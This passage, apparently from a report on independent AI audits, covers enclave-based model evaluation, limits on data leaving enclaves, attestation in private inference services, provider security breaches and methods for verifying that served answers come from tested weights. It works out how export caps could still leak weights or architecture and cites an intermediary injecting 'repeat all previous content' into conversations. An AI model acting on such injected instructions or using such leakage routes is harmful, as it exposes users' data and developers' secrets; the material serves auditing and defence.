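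An enclave makes this slow mode even slower, because it encrypts everything that passes between the CPU and the GPU. The enclave adds 0.6 seconds without the recording, compared with 0.05 seconds with it, because the CPU and GPU exchange many more messages. The hooks account for little of this overhead, which is almost the same in slow mode without vllm-lens.

NVIDIA describes the same pattern on its newer Blackwell chips, where sending work to the GPU securely is often the larger part of the overhead and slows small pieces of work most. Phala, which also sells enclave services, found that encryption can make an optimisation slow the software down. vLLM normally prepares its next step while it is still copying out the results of the last one. This saves about 3 milliseconds per step on an ordinary machine but adds about 4 in an enclave, because the encrypted copies have to wait for one another.

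The percentages in the last two columns compare the same software inside and outside an enclave, but an evaluator may care more about the total slowdown. Ordinary vLLM outside an enclave takes 0.445 seconds, while vllm-lens inside one takes 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. At that rate, five days of ordinary computing would take more than three weeks, so an evaluator with less than a week of access would need more machines or a smaller test. Most of the slowdown comes from switching off the recording, which makes the model 3.5 times slower on any machine, and not from encryption.

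The software could probably be faster. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest leaving the recording on for most of the model and using slow mode only for the layers an evaluator wants to read, because a probe at layer 40, for example, doesn't need hooks in the other layers. They consider the present speed good enough, which seems fair for a test that runs a few times before a model's release.

By November, the lower figure had become the headline. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for an event held jointly with Pour Demain, complains that evaluators can't see inside models and then advertises "5–7% extra inference time on a 744-billion-parameter model". That is the price of reading the model's answers. (Tlaie had moved to OpenMined in September to lead its work on audits.)

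### What a daily limit would allow

Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. The simplest restriction is a limit on the amount of data. Suppose that an evaluator may take out 1 gigabyte a day and that its code has somehow found a way to read the weights. At one byte per weight, a full copy of a model the size of GLM-5.1 would take

$$\frac{744\ \text{GB}}{1\ \text{GB per day}} = 744\ \text{days},$$

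or about two years. A thief who was content with a version rounded to four bits per weight would need only half as long. Either way, the model would probably be out of date before the theft was complete.

The same limit is very tight for an honest evaluator who wants raw activations. Take a model with 78 layers, each 6,144 numbers wide, and store each number in two bytes. The activations for one token then occupy

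$$78 \times 6{,}144 \times 2 = 958{,}464\ \text{bytes},$$

or about 0.96 megabytes. A gigabyte holds the activations for roughly 1,000 tokens, which is less than two pages of text. A test in which the model works as an agent, using tools and writing long plans, can easily produce a hundred times that.

The evaluator can cover many more tokens by doing more of its analysis inside the enclave. The daily allowance is enough for about 81,000 tokens if the evaluator exports activations from only one layer, and 500 million if it exports only a two-byte probe score per token. This works when the evaluator already knows what it is looking for. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar model may not know which layer matters or what a suspicious pattern looks like, and would have to send code or a request into the enclave to test each new idea. That is slower than analyzing the data on a laptop and gives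 the developer more operations to review.

### Why counting bytes is not enough

Capping the number of exported bytes limits exact copying of the weights. If the weights can't be compressed below a certain size, nobody can reconstruct all of them exactly from less data than that. But some of a developer's secrets are very small and could fit within the cap.

The width of the model is an example. To find it from the scores $z$, an evaluator doesn't need the scores for the whole vocabulary. About 7,000 scores from each of 7,000 prompts would be enough for a model 6,144 numbers wide. At four bytes per score that comes to

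$$7{,}000 \times 7{,}000 \times 4 = 196{,}000{,}000\ \text{bytes},$$

less than a fifth of one day's allowance. If the evaluator could write a report in its own words, it wouldn't need even that. "78 layers, 6,144 wide" takes up about 20 bytes.

Expert routing is similarly compact. There are about $4 \times 10^{14}$ ways to choose 8 experts out of 256, so recording each choice takes around 49 bits, or 6 bytes. If all 78 layers routed tokens this way, the complete routing of a token would need less than 500 bytes, about one two-thousandth of the space its activations need. Yet a competitor could use the routing of a few million tokens to learn a lot about how the model divides its work.

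An evaluator could also use permitted outputs to train an imitation of the model. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so a gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens of the model's answers. A limit that allows two pages' worth of activations therefore also allows a very large training set. The imitation wouldn't contain the original weights and might perform worse, but it could reproduce much of what made the model valuable. Word probabilities would make the training more efficient because they also show how the model ranked the tokens it didn't choose.

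Sensible rules for what leaves the enclave therefore have to account for the kind of data and how the evaluator produced it. The enclave could release averages over many prompts instead of individual readings, or round scores so coarsely that the equations for $W$ no longer have a precise solution. It could also limit the number of prompts and refuse certain combinations, such as final activations together with the full list of scores. Each of these measures limits what the evaluator can learn. For example, an average over 500 prompts can hide the three on which the model behaved dangerously.

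The limit at the exit also needs to account for earlier requests. One evaluator might collect final activations and another might collect scores for the same public prompts. Both could obey the rules, but if they later pooled their files, they could solve for $W$. A single limit would have to cover every evaluator that ever tested the model, and earlier evaluators might use it up before later ones started.

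### Hosts, checks and the tested model

Tinfoil's platform ran the enclave in the trial, so neither a developer nor an evaluator was the host. vLLM and vllm-lens are open source, and Pour Demain designed the evaluation harness and its access controls. This arrangement is better for an evaluator than the Gemini test, where Google wrote functions that nobody else could fully check. But a real developer might want to bring its own software, and McCann-Sayles and Verma say that the lab would bring its weights and "inference harness".

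Both parties are supposed to check the attestation and agree on the program beforehand. McCann-Sayles and Verma conclude, "Auditors know they're testing the correct weights." An auditor can confirm this for GLM-5.1 by downloading the public file and comparing its hash with that of the file in the enclave. A secret model has no public file, so the auditor would have to take the developer's word, as AVERI did.

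Deeper access makes it harder to link the evaluated model to the deployed one. A version without safety training has different weights from the public version, so their hashes won't match even if the developer is honest. Evidence that one came from the other, as in the compression step of the Cambridge protocol, would help only partly, because a finding about the unguarded version might reveal a capability that the public model still has without showing how often the public model would use it.

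Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may change a model considerably during a 20-day evaluation, so the results of a longer, more thorough test can apply to a version that the developer never releases.

### Who controls the exit

An automatic check can decide whether a score from 0 to 500 may leave the enclave. Activations and written findings need more judgement, and whoever makes that judgement can also block a result. Suppose that a week before a model's launch, an evaluator finds that a probe for test awareness responds to 40 percent of the evaluator's prompts. If the developer controls what leaves the enclave, it could hold the finding back for a trade secret review and release it a month later. The review might be sincere, since the probe does reveal something about the model's internals, but nobody outside could tell. The developer would also see the results and perhaps the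 probe, which the enclave was supposed to hide from it.

If the evaluator ran the exit, the developer would have to trust it not to approve its own excessive requests. An independent body would avoid both problems, but it would have to see sensitive material from each side. Enclaves were meant to replace this kind of trusted intermediary, although here it would handle only the outputs. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* proposes an oversight function to certify auditors, starting with voluntary pilots. The same body could perhaps certify whoever runs the exit, but that would be a larger job and would have to be done quickly enough for a week-long test.

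The alternative is to put the rules into a program that both sides read and the enclave attests. Such a program would apply the same rules even just before a product launch, and neither side could change it during the test. It would be good at enforcing formats and limits but poor at deciding whether a paragraph gives away a trade secret. *Auditor in a box*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explores using language models for this kind of work, so that parties who don't trust each other can still share information. A language model could check a finding inside the enclave without revealing it to the developer. But the evaluator writes the finding, and could try to word it so that the model lets a secret through.

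Some protection against suppression would be fairly easy to add. The parties could reserve a small channel for the main result that no reviewer may block. At one kilobyte a day, copying 744 gigabytes of weights would take about two million years. A kilobyte is still enough to leak details of the model's architecture, such as "78 layers, 6,144 wide", so the channel would have to accept only fields that both sides had agreed on, such as the number of prompts, the name of the test and the score. The enclave could also sign a public record each time the exit blocked a file, giving the file's size and the rule it broke. A developer could still delay a detailed report, but doing so would leave a record.

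*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented. Controlling what leaves the enclave is a large part of that gap. The trial demonstrated Pour Demain's access controls on a model with no secrets, and McCann-Sayles and Verma do not report any attempt to smuggle information past them. The European pilot that OpenMined and Pour Demain have proposed could include such an attempt. A team could act as a dishonest evaluator, with the full interface and a daily limit, and try to recover as much of an open model as possible. Since anyone can download the real weights, it would be easy to measure how much the team had recovered.

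## Private inference services: what users can verify about the model

An attestation from a test identifies what ran during the test. Linking the result to a public product requires the product's servers to attest to their model as well. Several companies already run models for users inside enclaves, which is usually called private inference. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta have versions in production. These companies built them to keep users' prompts private, and proving which model answers is a separate problem.

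The main design considered here comes from *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. The paper describes a design rather than a running service. In this design, the developer, the user and the company that hosts the machine don't trust one another.

### A session

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise a patient's record. The hospital's software, the client, asks the service for an attestation report. The client checks the chip maker's signature and compares the measurement in the report with the one published for the current serving software. If the measurements match, the client encrypts the record with the enclave's public key from the report. The enclave decrypts the record, runs the model and returns an encrypted summary. If they don't match, the client stops, so the record never leaves the hospital.

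Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler enclave service in which the host decrypts the prompt and forwards it to the enclave. This protects the developer's weights but not the user's data. Even in the version that keeps user data private, they treat it as optional for users to check the software, though they note that a user who can't check it has to trust the developer.

*OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design for Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, makes the check compulsory. It combines the evidence from both chips into one signed token, which the client verifies before sending anything. Attestation added two to six seconds to the start of each chat in Hazy Research's prototype. To avoid such a wait, OpenPcc stores the token at a gateway and gives it to many clients, which reduces the delay to a few milliseconds per request. But a token made before the client connected can't contain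 a nonce from that client, so it shows only that the machine was in order when the token was issued, which may have been some time ago.

The client also needs a trustworthy measurement to compare with. Hazy Research measured its running enclave once and published the result. A match therefore shows that the machine runs the same software Hazy Research ran, but not what that software is. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests from Apple's devices, publishes its software images in a transparency log. Outsiders can inspect the images but can't rebuild them, because Apple hasn't released the build process or much of the surrounding code. OpenPcc publishes everything needed for a reproducible build.

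### Three different claims

Users can easily infer too much from a successful session. Evidence that the operator can't read the prompt, that the published software is running, or that a particular set of weights is loaded isn't necessarily evidence for the other two claims.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the measurement doesn't identify the weights, because the program in the enclave is a general loader. They write that "the same enclave program may be used for different models." Everyone has to be able to read the program, so it can't contain secrets such as the weights. The weights arrive later, encrypted, and the developer's key service releases the key only to an enclave that passes attestation. The developer can therefore be sure that its weights went to the right program, but the user can't learn from this process which weights the developer sent.

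| | Operator can't read the prompt | Published software is running | Particular weights are loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Yes, if only the enclave can decrypt prompts | Yes, if the code is open and users can match it to the measurement | No |
| Private Cloud Compute | Yes, if the user trusts Apple's hardware | Yes, but outsiders can't rebuild it from source | Only if the measured software includes the weights |
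| *OpenPcc* | Yes, if the user trusts Intel and NVIDIA | Yes | Not among its stated goals |

Apple makes the chips, certifies them and runs the service, so a user who doubts Apple has no other company's assurance to rely on. *OpenPcc* criticises Google's private service for the same reason, although its comparison table gives Google full marks for separating those roles. The table covers seven properties, including encryption, deletion of user data and anonymity, but not the identity of the weights. Google Cloud similarly describes an attested session as evidence that an "authorized workload" is running.

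A reseller can attest its own software without having the model. On its catalogue page *OpenAI: o3*, Phala offers the closed model with an attestation it calls a "gateway report". A report on a gateway identifies the software that forwards the prompt. OpenAI has never released o3's weights, so customers have nothing to compare with the weights of whatever model produced the answer.

Adding the weights to the attestation isn't conceptually hard. The loader can hash them before it accepts any prompts, as the Cambridge protocol requires, and extend the software measurement $m$ with the result:

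$$m' = H\big(m \,\|\, H(W)\big).$$

To check that a service is running the model an evaluator tested, users need only the hash that the evaluator recorded during its test, not the weights $W$. The loader has to hash the decrypted weights because encrypted copies of the same weights have different hashes if their keys differ, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key.

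### What counts as the same model

Even with a matching hash, the public model can behave differently from the one that the evaluator tested. Suppose a tiny model is choosing between "Sorry" and "Sure" as the first word of its reply to a dangerous request. Its final activations are $(1, 2)$, its weights for "Sorry" are $(0.34, 0.34)$ and its weights for "Sure" are $(0.26, 0.37)$. The scores are

$$\text{Sorry: } 0.34 + 2(0.34) = 1.02, \qquad \text{Sure: } 0.26 + 2(0.37) = 1.00,$$

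so the model refuses. Now suppose that the public service loads the same file, hashes it, and then rounds each weight to one decimal place to save memory:

$$\text{Sorry: } 0.3 + 2(0.3) = 0.9, \qquad \text{Sure: } 0.3 + 2(0.4) = 1.1.$$

The model now complies, and the hash still matches because the program computed it before rounding. In a real model, most rounding errors partly cancel, but they can still change a close decision. Services do use such compression. For example, NEAR AI has a public configuration file for a model called GLM-5.3-Flash whose name includes "W4AFP8", which indicates four-bit weights and eight-bit activations. If the provider compresses the file before loading it, the hash changes, and a user who checks it can at least see that the file isn't the original.

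The system prompt, the text that a service puts before every conversation, can make a larger difference without changing the model's weights. For example, a service might tell the model that all its users are trained chemists, and the model might then answer questions that it refused in the test.

Safety filters are often separate models that block dangerous prompts or answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40 of an evaluator's 200 requests and a filter catches 35 of them. The evaluator would measure a failure rate of 20 percent without the filter and 2.5 percent with it. In private inference, a filter on the developer's ordinary servers can't read the encrypted conversation, so it has to run inside an enclave or on the user's device. If the filter has its own weights, they need a hash too.

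Some products also switch between models. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to different models from the one the user selected. An attestation for such a product would have to cover every model that might answer and the rules for choosing among them. Otherwise a developer could send suspected safety tests to its most cautious model, and every hash would still be correct.

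Tools are the hardest part of the service to verify. A model that can search the web may answer questions it couldn't answer alone, and its answers depend on what is online that day. An enclave can attest to the list of tools and the code that calls them, but not to what a website will return. A search also sends part of the conversation out of the enclave.

A developer could put all of this into one signed description, with hashes of the weights, filters, router and system prompt, and the settings for numerical precision and tools. Any change would then be visible. But developers may change their products faster than evaluators can test them, so somebody would have to decide which changes are too small to matter. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds its privacy infrastructure, lists software updates among the challenges for these architectures.

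### Weights of several terabytes

Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models have up to a few trillion weights. A model with two trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 4 terabytes. Eight H200 GPUs, the number used in Pour Demain's trial, have 1.128 terabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than three eight-GPU machines. The service also needs memory for users' conversations.

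When a model spans several machines, one practical arrangement is for each machine to check the others' attestations before sharing any keys. The client then checks only the machine it talks to, whose published code includes the rule for checking the rest. Traffic between machines also needs encryption, because it carries activations from which an attacker might reconstruct prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of their design. *OpenPcc*'s prototype ran Llama-3 8B, which takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, about 1/250 the size of the 4-terabyte example.

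Hashing is a smaller obstacle. A processor core that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would need 2,000 seconds for 4 terabytes, or about 33 minutes. But the machines can divide the file into $n$ pieces, hash them in parallel and then hash the list of results:

$$r = H\big(H(W_1)\,\|\,H(W_2)\,\|\,\cdots\,\|\,H(W_n)\big).$$

With 100 cores, this would take about 20 seconds. No single machine needs to hold the whole model, but the evaluator's enclave and the public service must split the file at the same points, or identical weights will produce different values of $r$.

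The memory limit also gives developers a reason to compress the model. At four bits per weight, the same model would occupy 1 terabyte and fit on one machine with 128 gigabytes to spare. That would make the enclave much simpler, but a score from the 16-bit version might not apply to the compressed one.

### How services fared under inspection

In November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos reported that they had planted fake secrets in about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and false login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If someone tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three providers showed signs of a leak. OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many providers, removed three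 of them. It also withdrew its zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, according to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

OpenRouter didn't name the three in its announcement. Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that one was apparently Phala, which sells only enclave-based inference. The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attack also relied on a break-in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Miller concludes that an enclave would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an earlier attack, on June 1, in which an attacker exploited a bug in its cloud interface to change other customers' confidential virtual machines.

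NEAR AI was using an enclave, but the software inside it had a flaw. The company serves models with SGLang, an open-source program that has a control route for updating a model's weights. This route can execute data it receives as code, so it is supposed to be protected by an administrator password, which NEAR AI never set. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker got a request past the company's proxy to one of the control routes and ran malicious code. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), on November 8 the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

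Even if a client had verified that NEAR AI's server started with exactly the published software, its prompt could still have been exposed. The incident also reveals a weakness in attesting weights. If a running server can accept new weights, a hash taken at startup may no longer match the model that answers. The server would have to block such updates, or hash the new weights and issue a new attestation.

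At Venice, a reseller of private inference, the user's prompt was encrypted, but the key for encrypting the answer was sent with it in a readable header, which Venice's server rewrote on every request. An insider, or anyone who broke into that server, could have substituted another key and read the answer. KTibow, the researcher who reported this, also warned that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction such as "repeat all previous content" into a conversation. This is also a concern for evaluators, because an intermediary that can insert instructions might be able to tell the model to be more careful.

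Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw in Venice's encryption. At NEAR AI, reviewers from a company called teemoon had flagged the missing password in August but missed the two steps that made the attack possible. Miller knows of no bug bounty that covers these services and only one professional audit of their underlying software, a 2025 review of a component called dstack.

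The failures were in configuration, ordinary software and the handling of keys, and none of these accounts describes anyone breaking the chips' encryption. The failures came from a few small companies, so they don't show how often private inference services fail in general. Outsiders could find some of the problems because much of the code was public. *OpenPcc* notes that Google publishes neither the code nor the software images for its private service, so similar mistakes there would be harder for outsiders to spot.

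### How far the leading developers had gone

By December 2026, OpenAI was testing private inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman announced the trial on November 25. OpenAI listed the feature as an alpha, an early test version. It gave no date for general release and was still adding hardware for a wider rollout.

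A companion system, Private Safety Processing, looks for misuse across related conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's staff see only an alert's category and severity, not the conversation. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

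Anthropic's plans for customers focused on stored data. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept 30 days of data retention. The next month Anthropic announced a scheme that keeps this data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys, and sends automated alerts to the customer. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), says that Anthropic aimed to make the scheme generally available later that autumn. Customer control over stored data doesn't stop an operator from reading a prompt while the model is processing it. Anthropic has published white papers on using enclaves to prevent this, but there is no sign that it had opened such a service to customers.

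Cohere, a smaller developer, had gone further. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the company began offering its own models in enclaves in September, on machines dedicated to one customer. Each answer comes with an attestation report on the hardware, software and security policies. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* names an Intel service as the verifier, so the customer doesn't have to rely on Cohere for that check. Cohere also plans to publish its serving software, but neither source lists the model's weights among the things a customer can verify.

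As of December 2026, there was no sign that any leading developer attested the weights behind its main service. Commercial pressure was mostly about privacy. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in its retention policy. Customers worried about leaks have an obvious reason to pay for an enclave, but a weight hash mostly benefits evaluators, regulators and the public.

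### An evaluator among the customers

An evaluator could use private inference without negotiating a special test. It could open an account, check the attestation and send its 500 secret questions about breaking into computer networks. The developer wouldn't see the questions if the enclave worked, and the evaluator would receive the answers directly.

Apple hosts its service on its own hardware, whereas *OpenPcc* lets a provider use chips that other companies vouch for. The provider chooses the code that handles the prompts, though much of it may be open source. The evaluator can read and rebuild that code with *OpenPcc*, but can only inspect the published images with Apple. In either case, the evaluator's own client can check the attestation, which is better than relying on a token from the developer, as AVERI did in the Gemini test.

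Safety alerts can also reveal information about an evaluation. Five hundred questions about network intrusions would probably set off a misuse monitor. Under a system like Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would learn the category and severity of the alerts, and might guess that someone was running a test. It could then stop the test by acting against the account on the basis of those alerts. But it couldn't withhold a bad result, because it would never receive the results.

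If a developer can't tell an evaluator from its ordinary customers, it also can't easily prepare a special model for the evaluator. Apple, for example, sends requests through an outside relay so that the service can't link them to a user's internet address. Such a test runs on the public product itself, including its filters and system prompt, which partly links the tested model to the deployed one even without a weight hash. A business account would undermine this anonymity, because the developer knows who pays for it. A router inside the enclave could also treat prompts that look like tests differently, even if the evaluator is anonymous.

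That link also lasts only until the developer changes the product. If the developer used a general loader to load new weights, the measurement would stay the same, so neither the evaluator nor the users would see a difference in the attestation.

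## Checking served answers against the tested weights

No leading developer attests the weights behind its main service, so an evaluator who has tested a model in an enclave needs another way to find out whether the answers the public receives come from the same weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety commitments, records an April 2026 goal to build a prototype of "provable inference" by September 30. Anthropic defined this as a technique for signing a model's outputs so that they are "attributable to a specific set of model weights".

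Anthropic was thinking less of outside evaluators than of sophisticated attackers, who might break in after training and modify a model to sabotage the company's work or serve their own goals. An October 19 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company met the goal, with a prototype that runs on production systems and checks that outputs come from particular weights. Anthropic also now signs all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one rare and harmless fault. It has renamed the project "inference verification" because "provable" suggested a narrower approach than it thinks necessary. The update doesn't explain how the check works or offer outsiders a way to run it.

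A signature alone wouldn't prove to users that an answer came from the tested weights. It shows who vouched for the answer, but a developer could sign one model's output under another model's name. The user would still have lasting evidence of what the developer claimed, which becomes useful once somebody can test the claim.

### Running the tested model again

The most direct test is to run the model again and compare. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a system of this kind to catch a hacker who takes over a company's servers and smuggles out the weights inside ordinary answers. Adapted for an outside evaluator, it would work roughly like this:

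1. The service logs every prompt and answer, along with the model version, the code version and the random seed. It publishes a hash of the log, so that it can't edit the records later.
2. Only then does a checker draw a random sample of records.
3. A separate machine loads the tested weights, confirms their hash and processes each sampled prompt together with its logged answer.
4. At every position, the machine compares the token in the log with the token that the tested model would have chosen.
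5. If they differ by too much, somebody investigates.

The seed matters because a language model normally picks at random among the likely next tokens. A computer derives those choices from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed should give the same choices. The developer shouldn't be free to choose the seed. If the tested model refused a dangerous request only one time in ten, a developer could try seeds until it got a refusal, and the logged answer would pass the check.

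The third step takes less time than producing the answer. A model generates an answer one token at a time but can process a finished one in a single pass, which Rinberg and colleagues put at 3 to 10 times the speed of generating it.

The checker needs the weights, however, so users cannot check a closed model themselves, as *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes. An enclave on the developer's premises could run the check for them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that works even when the model is too big for the enclave. The service runs on ordinary machines, which record the activations at a few boundaries between groups of layers and send the client hashes of those activations. Later the client picks one group. The enclave loads only that group's weights, checks the recorded activations against the hashes, repeats the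 calculation and reports whether its result matches the recorded one.

Suppose an 80-layer model has 20 such groups and the developer has altered one of them. A check of one random group would catch the change one time in 20. If the developer had substituted an entirely different model, a check of almost any group should fail. To show that the served model is the one the evaluator tested, the hashes of the weights in each group would also have to match those the evaluator recorded during its test.

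### Why honest answers differ

A GPU can give a different answer when it runs the same weights, prompt and seed again. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, when rounding to three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums into pieces, and the order in which it adds them depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is processing in the same batch.

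These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and every later token depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and produced 80 different answers.

Their test, Token-DiFR, measures how close each choice was. A common sampling method adds a random number $g_i$, fixed by the seed, to each token's score $\ell_i$ and picks the token with the highest total:

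$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i,$$

where $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. The checker recalculates these totals and measures the gap between its own favourite and the token in the log:

$$\delta = z_{\text{best}} - z_{\text{logged}}.$$

If the favourite token has a total of 4.31 and the logged token has 4.29, rounding could explain the gap of 0.02. If the logged token has 2.10, the gap is 2.21, and a different model or setting is a much more likely explanation. Because the checker feeds in the logged answer, one flipped token doesn't affect the comparison for the tokens after it.

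To set the tolerance, Karvonen and colleagues ran honest copies of three open models on different GPUs and configurations. They then measured how well the test could detect deliberate changes while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest batches. It detected compression to four bits per weight almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of only the model's working memory of the conversation. For one model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to distinguish from normal variation between GPUs.

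Someone also has to decide which copies count as honest. HuggingFace's widely used software ran the same model with deviations about as large as those from compressing the working memory, so the team left it out of the main calibration. Including it would make the test less strict.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that a checker does not need a tolerance if the service records the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the GPUs divided the work, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch for every run. With these fixed, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, except with some software for compressed models, in which parallel threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish.

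Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several NVIDIA GPUs on a CPU. In tests on a small model, Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate values in an attention block. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced NVIDIA GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. An evaluator could therefore check answers without owning the same chips as the developer. But Cankaya's program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, and most leading models are of that type. The developer would also have to reveal its serving software and batch sizes to the checker, which is another reason to run the check in an enclave.

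### How many answers to check

Suppose that 1 percent of a service's answers come from a different model, and that the check always detects them. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.951,$$

or about 95 percent. It makes almost no difference whether the service gave a million answers that day or a billion. If the check recognises only half of the swapped answers, the chance falls to about 78 percent, and the checker needs roughly 600 samples to get back to 95.

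False alarms cause more trouble, because if the check wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, an honest service also has a 95 percent chance of at least one alarm in a sample of 300. The checker should expect about three alarms from the honest service and six from the dishonest one, and often can't tell them apart from a single sample. This is a strong reason to use exact recomputation, at least as a second test for answers that fail the first.

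The samples also have to be independent. Cankaya calculates that checking 50 batches of 64 answers each, 3,200 in total, gives a 96 percent chance of catching a developer who misreports 0.1 percent of its records. But all the answers in a batch normally come from the same weights. If the developer swaps the model for whole batches, the checker has really drawn only 50 samples, and the chance is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049.$$

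Drawing the 3,200 answers from different batches would bring the figure back to 96 percent. This should be possible, because in Cankaya's experiments an answer was affected by the number of other requests in its batch but never by their text.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch rare, targeted substitutions. If a developer used a different model for ten conversations out of a million, a random sample of 300 would have about a 0.3 percent chance of including any of the ten.

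### What the log leaves out

All these calculations hold only if the log is complete. A developer could answer some users from a second cluster of machines and never log those conversations. The checker would draw 300 records from the first cluster, and all 300 would match.

Rinberg and colleagues assume a trusted, append-only log and a gateway that lets no answer leave the data centre without a matching prompt. These assumptions suit their problem, in which the company runs the gateway and is guarding against a hacker on the inference servers. An outside evaluator, however, has to guard against the company itself. The evaluator also has to trust whoever draws the sample to keep the choice secret until the log is fixed. It must trust the checker too or, if an enclave does the checking, the chip maker.

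If each user received a signed copy of the answer and its place in the log, anyone whose conversation was missing could prove the omission. An evaluator could also collect signed answers from volunteers and sample those instead of the developer's log. A missing conversation would still go undetected if its user neither checked the log nor shared the signed answer. Keeping the log also means keeping users' conversations, which conflicts with promises of zero data retention unless only an enclave can decrypt them.

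*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which Cankaya co-wrote, proposes recording all the traffic into and out of a cluster, so that the evidence doesn't come from the developer's own servers. That would make it harder to hide answers served by a known cluster, but the proposal doesn't cover undeclared machines.

### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a particular set of weights produced an answer without revealing the weights or asking anyone to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. It then writes the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all.

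Random challenges keep the checking cheap. Suppose the developer claims that $a_i b_i = c_i$ for $n$ multiplications. Instead of checking each one, a verifier can pick a random number $r$ after the developer has committed to its values, and ask whether

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r^i (a_i b_i - c_i) = 0.$$

If even one multiplication is wrong, at most $n$ values of $r$ can make the sum zero. There are around $2^{124}$ possible values, so the developer has almost no chance of passing the check with a wrong multiplication. Further rounds of challenges let the verifier confirm the sum without adding it up.

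The difficulty is that the proof takes a long time to make. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. By November 2026, Solberg could prove 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU (*Sable*, 2026). Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own serving software. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also lists a figure from a company called Attestable, and Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

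| System | Model | Tokens processed per second | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | under 200 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 135 MiB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 111 | 18.8 MB |

These speeds come from different hardware and security settings, so they give only a rough idea of progress. FlashProve's speed also looks better than it is, because by default each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only the one token after the window. That takes about nine seconds of GPU time per checked token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly.

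Sable checks the whole reply, including the random sampling, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve does hide the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs much less computation, in which the service commits to its intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals those along a path through the network. But the service also has to reveal the weights along that path, which a developer with a secret model would probably refuse to do.

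To make the calculation exact, Sable replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. The converted model's top choice of next token matches the original's at only 86.3 percent of positions, although its scores on two standard benchmarks are close. To link the tested model to the deployed one, the evaluator would have to test the converted version and the developer would have to serve it, as with the compressed model in the Cambridge protocol.

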